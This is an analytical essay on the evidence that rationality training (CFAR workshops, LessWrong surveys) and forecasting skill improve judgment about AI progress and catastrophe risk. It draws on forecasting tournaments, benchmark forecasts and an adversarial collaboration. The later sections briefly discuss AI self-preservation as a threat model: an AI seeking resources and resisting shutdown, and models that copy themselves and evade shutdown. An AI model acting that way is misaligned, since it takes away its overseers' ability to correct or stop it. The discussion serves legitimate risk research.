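Results without a control group are easy to misread. *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, a participant's account, compares the 0.36 gain in satisfaction with work to a typical effect of about 0.3 for antidepressants. But the antidepressant figure is the difference between people who took the drug and people who took a placebo, who often improve too, while the 0.36 includes the effects of everything that changed in a year. The participant agreed when a reader objected that the study had no control group.

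### Graduates' careers

CFAR also tried to measure its effect on the world. In May 2016 it surveyed its alumni, and staff judged from the answers that 18% of the people surveyed were now on a high-impact path, that this path was much better than their old one, and that CFAR had played a significant part in the change. According to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, in January 2017 CFAR published case studies of its impact on extinction-level risks, covering MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and an online discussion platform called Arbital.

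Dan Keys explained in a LessWrong discussion that CFAR's 2017 impact report was about CFAR's contribution to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and counts AI safety among its main causes. The report left out personality measures because they seemed less relevant to that contribution.

Career changes are a poor measure of accuracy, especially when the people counting them have a view about which careers are best. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe. If a participant raised her estimate from 5% to 20% and took a job in AI safety, CFAR's staff would probably have counted her as a success, even though her estimate had become less accurate. They probably wouldn't have counted a participant who lowered his estimate from 20% to 5% and left the field, even though his judgment had improved.

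Salamon's account of the old workshops strengthens this concern. She says in CFAR's update that she paid most attention to participants who might do good work on AI safety, give money or spread the community's culture. She also thinks she and her colleagues presented themselves as having more authority about what to believe than they deserved. Some graduates may have moved into AI safety because the arguments persuaded them, and others because people they admired cared about it.

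Dan Keys defends CFAR's mix of measures by saying that no definitive test of rationality exists, and he describes the personality scales as mainly a sanity check on whether the workshop does anything. His argument is fair for rationality as a whole, but one part of rationality, forecasting accuracy, already has a good measure, which the Good Judgment Project had been using to score thousands of volunteers since 2011.

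### The workshops since 2025

CFAR resumed workshops with a three-day trial in Berkeley in June 2025. Full-length workshops followed in California that November and near Austin, Texas, in January 2026.

About two-thirds of CFAR's workshop material is old. The new part is about "who-ness", a term CFAR says it can't yet define precisely, but which has to do with pride, energy and feeling like the author of one's own actions. One new class, which is closer to research on judgment, teaches people to notice when they have answered an easier question than the one they meant to. Participants judge one another, work out which easy questions they relied on, and then check their judgments by talking to the person they judged. This gives them some of the quick feedback that makes calibration training work.

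Salamon says the biggest change is in how staff treat guests. She now tries not to influence people unless she is equally willing to let them influence her, and she believes the November workshop achieved this. Her evidence is that instructors felt relaxed, enjoyed reading the exit surveys and heard guests say how friendly everyone was. This suggests the workshop was pleasant, but people can also adopt their hosts' opinions in a friendly atmosphere.

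Some people who knew the old workshops are wary. In the comments on CFAR's announcement, a former employee advised against attending, saying that some staff had put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests and might do so again. Another commenter said that CFAR had helped many people but had also fairly often damaged their thinking because of group dynamics.

The organisers say in the announcement that they care a lot about true beliefs and accurate predictions, but they list what data to collect as an unsolved puzzle and ask readers for suggestions. Participants fill in a survey at the end, and they can ask for a refund if, two weeks after returning home, they don't think the workshop was worth it. Neither the survey nor the refund offer shows whether participants' predictions have become more accurate.

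A direct test would be possible but slow. CFAR could hold a lottery for places and ask winners and losers to forecast the same 50 events over the following year. It would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.26 standard deviations. The winners would fill more than nine workshops of 25, which is a lot for an organisation with part-time staff, although the old CFAR ran about sixty retreats in eight years. Also scoring everyone's forecasts before the workshop would reduce the number of people needed.

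### What surveys of LessWrong users add

LessWrong users have surveyed the site's readers since 2009, and some surveys tested reasoning. In 2012 CFAR added five questions, and about 1,100 people answered at least one. CFAR then compared the third of respondents most involved in the site with the third least involved, based on things like how much they had read, how long they had been members and whether they went to meetups.

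| | Earlier research | Least involved | Most involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the puzzle about Jack and Anne | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| Solved a puzzle about two hospitals | 22% | 75% | 93% |

In the hospital puzzle, people judge whether a hospital with 45 births a day or one with 15 will have more days when over 60% of the babies are girls. The smaller one will, because small samples vary more. Adjusting for intelligence and college entrance test scores barely reduced the gaps between the two groups.

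Involvement made no clear difference to anchoring. Respondents wrote down a random number and then guessed the height of the world's tallest redwood in feet. Among Americans, each increase of 100 in the random number raised guesses by about 9 feet in the least involved group and about 17 feet in the most involved group. This fits the experiments in which warnings failed to reduce anchoring.

A later survey, in 2023, came closer to measuring forecasting. Respondents gave probabilities for about six questions, such as whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 by the end of 2024 and whether the US stock market would rise. The 80 people who answered all of them had an average Brier score of 0.213, where lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The 35 who had read all or nearly all of Yudkowsky's main essays on rationality averaged 0.212, and the 39 who had been in the community for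 more than five years averaged 0.202. These differences could easily be due to chance, and six questions are far too few to rule out a real benefit.

The 2024 survey tested for the mistake in the Linda problem, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them. Half of the respondents gave separate probabilities for new US tariffs and for government spending cuts, and the other half gave one probability for both happening. On average, people gave 23% for the cuts and 26% for both, which is inconsistent. Those who had read nearly all of Yudkowsky's essays gave 23% for the cuts and 19% for both, which is at least consistent. But the essays discuss this exact mistake, so the result suggests near transfer (applying a lesson to similar problems) at best. People who had attended a full CFAR workshop gave 14% and 27%, but there were only 15 of them.

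None of these comparisons can separate the effects of what people learned from differences in who joined. People who enjoy probability puzzles are more likely to read hundreds of essays on reasoning, and those who find the puzzles tedious will probably leave. Adjusting for intelligence doesn't remove differences in curiosity or in how much effort people put into a survey.

Comparing workshop graduates with people who didn't attend can make a workshop look more effective than it was. In CFAR's 2015 study, 34% of participants solved the puzzle about Jack and Anne before their workshop, and 43% solved it afterward. Even the 34% was well above the success rate among students in the original research, perhaps partly because some participants had read LessWrong. If CFAR had tested only its graduates and compared them with those students, the workshop would have seemed to triple the success rate.

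## How skilled forecasters have done on AI progress

Superforecasters have not been more accurate than specialists on the AI questions that have resolved, and both groups have usually expected too little progress. The fourth premise, that the gain from training shows up in checkable AI forecasts, therefore has little support so far. The evidence is also indirect, because it comes from comparing superforecasters, who owe most of their accuracy to things other than training, with experts, the public and simple rules. Nobody appears to have compared trained and untrained people on questions about AI.

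### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), calls it the largest forecasting tournament ever held on threats to human survival. Its 172 questions covered subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first forecast alone, then debated the questions with others from their own group, and later joined teams that mixed superforecasters with experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the incentives rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

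By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Some were about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on questions from many academic subjects (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
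| Score on questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology. Their misses on AI may therefore come from a general habit of expecting little change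 rather than a specific problem with judging AI.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public scored far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, but they probably also differed in knowledge and effort, so this gap is weak evidence about the effect of training.

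Individual forecasters did no better than two rules that need no skill, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

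### Worried forecasters and the year 2025

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast what would happen in 2025. The survey is a good test of whether people who worry about AI catastrophe exaggerate how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped to analyse the results. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

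These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| | When the survey began | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
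| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Overall, the respondents did not overestimate AI progress. Their forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on the other two benchmarks. They expected about half the revenue the companies achieved. They most clearly overestimated how much the public would come to share their concern.

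The FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than it was because two errors roughly cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the top score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered after.

Respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI's models would reach "high" risk on the company's scale for helping people make biological and similar weapons, and the models did reach it. Many had doubted that a model could give much useful help to people with little training. The Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* in July 2025, and Epoch AI describes a study from that year in which superforecasters and biology experts also drastically underestimated how much such help models could give.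 These forecasts are closer to AI risk than forecasts of benchmark scores are, because they concern a capability that could contribute to a catastrophe, but they don't predict whether anyone will use a model to cause an epidemic.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer. About 77% of these ranges contained it, varying by question from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. That is much better than the petroleum engineers did on general knowledge, even after feedback. But fewer than half of the respondents gave usable ranges, and with only seven questions, the same people could have looked badly calibrated if the year had gone slightly differently.

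Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher scores on the five benchmarks. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate on average than those of respondents who expected human-level AI later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Some people expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Accurate benchmark forecasts for one year therefore can't show whose date for human-level AI is right.

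### An expert panel that keeps revising

The best ongoing record is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions. In the first three surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, superforecasters tended to expect less progress. Both groups expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

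Some of the panel's forecasts were out of date within weeks. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the model did so by solving 5 of only 15 problems, so each one was worth nearly seven percentage points.

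The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from summer 2025 and spring 2026 to a question about how important AI will be by 2040. On its scale, level 7 is the most important technology of a decade and level 8 that of a century. The average expert who answered both times moved from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster from 7.50 to 7.89. The public barely moved. Superforecasters started lower and moved nearly twice as far as experts, which is what skilled people should do when the news keeps contradicting them. Nobody will know until 2040 whether they moved too far or not far enough.

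The same survey asked about time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

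Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months by November. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. That figure doesn't settle the panel's question because it is for 50% success, an easier standard. But models had nearly reached the panel's forecast by May, so the forecast will almost certainly turn out too low.

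In this survey, superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts did. They expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Assuming that AI will outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work before 2100, the superforecasters' median date for this was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. That question will be resolved by whether most of the panel agrees that such AI exists, so the answers are partly forecasts of other people's opinions. Questions like this are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its description of an earlier one, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

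### The Millennium Prize forecast

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced prizes for these seven mathematics problems in 2000, and people had since solved only one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

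On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026).

The panel's forecasts for early dates are the better test of its judgment. It gave a 10% chance for 2027, and the solution came within 13 months of the survey. Its 60% chance by 2040 is less informative, because almost any high number would look reasonable after an early success.

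The 10% may still earn a good score. Under the question's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, which requires general acceptance by mathematicians and at least two years since publication. A solution published in September 2026 can't qualify before late 2028. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed this when he made his forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. Because he read the rules, his 2% will probably earn an excellent Brier score even though AI solved a problem in 2026. Reading the rules carefully is a real forecasting skill, but it wouldn't help somebody who wanted to know how capable AI was about to become.

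Mayland's 40% for 2030 was about twice the panel's median. The biggest influence on his forecast was a statement in January 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Mayland had to judge whether this was hype. Many of the experts with high forecasts also cited Hassabis, along with AI's rapid gains on mathematics benchmarks. Those with low forecasts tended to dismiss company statements, and one quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

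Many of the low forecasters also argued from the base rate of one solution in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another within t years is 1 − e^(−t/25), or about 19% by the end of 2030. Mayland thought this was the wrong way to count, because mathematicians had worked on the problems for about a century on average before 2025. One solution in roughly 700 problem-years implies only about a 4% chance that any of the remaining six would fall by 2030. The two reference classes are both reasonable, but their estimates differ by a factor of nearly five, and both are based on human mathematicians working without AI. Experts with high forecasts mostly ignored base rates or argued that AI had made them irrelevant, and their forecasts on this question were closer to the outcome.

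Forecasters on Metaculus gave similar answers to a stricter question. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus, 2024) asks when an AI system will solve one independently and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast from 17 people was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030.

### Base rates and steep trends

The Good Judgment Project taught people to start from how often something has happened before. This is good advice when the world changes slowly, because most years resemble the year before and most dramatic news turns out to matter little. It can mislead when something is growing fast, because every past value is lower than the one being forecast.

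In the AI Digest survey, for example, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the median forecast for public concern about technology, but much less accurate for the top FrontierMath score. A respondent who expected public concern to stay at 0.4% would have missed by 0.2 percentage points, while the median forecast missed by 1.4. A respondent who expected the FrontierMath score to stay at 2% would have missed by 39 points, while the median forecast missed by less than one.

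Forecasters can also use a growth rate as a base rate, as Mayland did to forecast what share of US ride-hailing trips self-driving cars would provide. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024 and seemed to be doubling every year, so he forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027. Mayland suspects that experts were too quick to infer what companies can build and regulators will allow from what AI can do. If he is right, superforecasters' habit of expecting slow change will help them predict how society uses AI, even though it has made their forecasts of AI capabilities worse.

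A forecast that extends a trend depends on which trend the forecaster chooses. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about an earlier METR update, says that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. Starting from a one-hour horizon, two years of growth would give 9 hours at the old pace and 100 at the new one. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but a doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year.

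AI progress might also speed up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR investigated Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

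Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, shows how hard it is to know when to abandon a trend. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, a little above what the long-run trend implied. In February, METR estimated that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by December. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. Her original forecast therefore looks closer than the correction, but this isn't conclusive, because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and Cotra had doubted that it could measure such long horizons at all. The most accurate forecasters in the Good Judgment Project rarely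 made revisions as large as hers.

Other trends have an upper limit. No model can score above 100% on SWE-bench Verified, and progress often slows before that point, which may be why people overestimated scores on it. On RE-Bench, a few respondents forecast scores higher than the problems allow.

A real trend can also be a poor measure of progress. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time hardly depends on how one handles uncertainty about human completion times, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so equal steps on METR's chart don't always mean equal progress.

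Work inside companies may be harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that extrapolating the METR trend gives 80% time horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse when METR tested judgment. AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful. A forecaster can therefore predict a benchmark result correctly but misjudge how much it will matter, which is another reason not to treat accuracy about benchmarks as accuracy about risk.

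### How much the surprises prove

A defender of superforecasters could say that the tournament's four AI results mostly reflect one surprise. Language models improved faster after 2022 than almost anyone expected, and a forecaster who missed that was likely to get all four questions wrong.

The reply is strong, and it makes a large difference to how much the tournament's results favour the experts. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts', so the results would favour the experts' numbers by about 65 to 1. If instead the results depended entirely on how fast AI improved, so that progress fast enough for Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would be the chance of gold alone, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The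 results would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but nearer the second case. Evidence of 4 to 1 is useful, though a long record on other subjects could easily outweigh it.

The reply is less convincing for later forecasts. By late 2025, LEAP's members could read about the tournament's misses, yet their medians for programming problems and time horizons were still too low, which looks more like a habit than bad luck. Commentators also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. By July 2026, the institute had announced that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on the institute's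 own benchmark (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In another contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by a margin too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

Still, these later misses are also not independent, and people are more likely to write about a forecast that failed than one that came close. The misses are good evidence that forecasters of all kinds have tended to underestimate progress in AI capabilities, but poor evidence about whether training helps, because people with and without it made the same mistake. A training course could have improved everyone's forecasts by about 7%, as one did in geopolitics, and an error this large and widely shared would have hidden the gain.

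Some of the tournament's other questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

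## Whether forecasting skill settles disputes about AI catastrophe

Forecasting skill has not settled how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a chance of human extinction about eight times as high as superforecasters did, and months of debate barely changed that. Participants who did best on the short-run questions did not give clearly higher or lower risks than the rest. The fifth premise, that accuracy on checkable questions shows who gives better probabilities of catastrophe, therefore has very little direct support.

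### The tournament's estimates

The tournament asked about human extinction and about catastrophes, meaning events that kill at least 10% of the world's population within five years. These are the median estimates for the period up to 2100:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
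| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The figures for AI come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), and the totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The 3% is the median among AI experts. It is easily confused with the 6% that experts across all the tournament's subjects gave for extinction from any cause.

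The experts were not a random sample of specialists in their fields. Some were AI researchers from leading laboratories, and others were generalists who study threats to humanity professionally. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in catastrophic risk.

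Participants had four months to discuss the questions and could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will show they were wrong. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That pattern also fits a simpler explanation, which is that these forecasters may expect AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable than it is now.

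Some participants blame the format in their comments on the institute's announcement. They say that written threads were too slow for such complicated subjects, that many notes were hasty, and that being on a team may have made people stubborn.

The Forecasting Research Institute hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. After 38 questions had resolved, it compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of several long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

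Forecasting skill may still be relevant. Luck in the accuracy scores weakens any correlation, and many of the 38 questions were about climate technology or weapons, so the scores are a poor measure of who understands AI. Superforecasters and experts also often agreed about near-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction, so the results for 2025 do little to show which group is right about 2100.

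### Why nobody can score the estimates soon

Suppose humanity reaches 2100 without AI having caused its extinction. Someone who gave extinction a 0.38% chance thought this outcome 99.62% likely, and someone who gave it 3% thought it 97% likely. The strength of the evidence is the ratio between the two:

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

If humanity survives the century, a person who began it thinking 0.38% and 3% were equally credible estimates of the risk of extinction would end it 50.7% confident in the lower one. She would need about 86 independent results like this to favour the lower estimate by ten to one, and there will be only one. Extinction would favour the higher estimate by about eight to one, but nobody would be alive to use that evidence.

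The question about catastrophes distinguishes the forecasts slightly better. If AI causes none by 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 2.13% over the experts' 12% by about 1.11 to 1. Even a much wider disagreement would remain unsettled, because survival until 2100 would favour an estimate of 0.12% over one of 20% by only 1.25 to 1.

### Paying people to predict one another

Forecasts about 2100 cannot yet be checked against outcomes, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to give their own probabilities and also to predict what other participants would say. It could compare those predictions with the group's actual answers within months, and it paid bonuses to people who both predicted well and wrote persuasive explanations. The institute describes this as a test of whether such scores are an early sign of reliable long-range forecasts.

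Someone who can predict what informed people will say has probably understood their arguments, and may therefore judge the subject better. In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

That isn't evidence that the risks are low, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 give extinction a 0.5% chance, the other 40 give it 10%, and everyone expects the group's median to match their own view. The median is 0.5%, so the 60 get perfect scores for predicting it and the 40 get bad ones. If 60 people had said 10% and 40 had said 0.5%, those who said 10% would look like the skilled ones. The true risk doesn't affect the scores in either case. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it, as they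 would if they assumed that others shared their views.

The method can also reward conformity. A person scored only on matching the group has no reason to report something the others have missed, unless she expects them to notice it too. Asking separately for her own probability helps, because she can then give 10% as her own estimate and 0.5% as her prediction of the group's.

### How wording changes the answers

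The institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, such a question. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panel members would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts said 23% would choose "rapid". The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

The two statements mean different things. Two panel members could both answer 23% for different reasons. One might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. The other might be certain that progress won't be rapid but expect 23% of colleagues to say it was.

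Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the mistake, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and announcement. According to the corrected text, the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will choose the rapid scenario. Staff defended the question, arguing that a panel's vote can be checked in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". That is a fair reason to ask it, but readers can't tell from the answers what the experts believed about AI. A second question asking directly for the probability of rapid progress would have helped.

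A reader also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, so a panel member who expected less had no slower option to choose. Someone from the institute replied that "best match" covers slower progress too. That is true, but a list whose lowest option is ambitious can still push answers upwards through anchoring.

Wording has a much larger effect on small probabilities. In another of the institute's surveys, members of the public gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events such as dying from lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. The examples may explain part of the difference, since they were anchors. An employee of the institute thinks superforecasters and experts were probably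 less affected, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and experts had often already formed a view. But even an effect a thousand times weaker would be larger than the gap between 0.38% and 3%.

### The 2023 collaboration

The institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the advice of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

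The design answered several complaints about the tournament. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants did the following:

1. They wrote out their forecasts and reasons on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if a discussion turned hostile. The sceptics also read a set of arguments for taking AI risk seriously and questioned outside specialists.
2. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side. Each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for questions that might change their minds.
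3. Participants and staff came up with about 250 such questions. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the best, and about an hour each on four.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Debate caused little of even that small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

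Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two sides had not listened to each other or understood each other's arguments. The evidence is against this, because when participants listed the other side's best arguments at the end, their lists closely matched what the other side had written. Sceptics could explain why an AI with almost any goal might seek resources and resist shutdown, and concerned participants could explain why killing every human would be hard. People can summarise an argument without understanding it deeply, and some participants still felt misunderstood. But the sceptics remained unconvinced after 80 hours, which is evidence against the view that they only needed to hear the case properly.

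### What a crux is worth

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, there should be good cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's view on the matter in dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example based on the best crux for a typical concerned participant. She thinks there is a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe and a 20% chance that some event will happen by 2030. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Her numbers are consistent, because the two possible estimates average out to her current one:

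0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

Her expected change is therefore zero. It has to be, because if she expected to end up with a lower estimate, she should lower it now. The expected size of the change, ignoring its direction, is:

0.20 × 18.8 + 0.80 × 4.7 ≈ 7.5 percentage points

Rosenberg and colleagues compare resolving each crux with learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which would remove all of a person's uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a probability p is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With logarithms to base 2, the woman in the example has an uncertainty of 0.81 now and would have 0.77 on average after the crux resolved, a reduction of about 5%. For the median sceptic, resolving the best crux would reduce uncertainty by about 10%.

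A question can be informative for each person without bringing them together. The best one for closing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. These are the answers of two participants, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, whose result was typical of pairs from opposite sides:

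| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers will find this | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if they find it | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If testers found that AI has these abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael would widen to 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The gap would narrow, to 19.2 points, only if testers found no such abilities. Combining Blake's and Yael's probabilities for the finding gives about 22%, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues use a different measure of disagreement and report a reduction of 5.35%, but by either measure about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

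Even this small gain depends on giving weight to Blake's view of the crux. The expected gap does not shrink under Yael's probabilities, since she can't expect her own estimate to fall.

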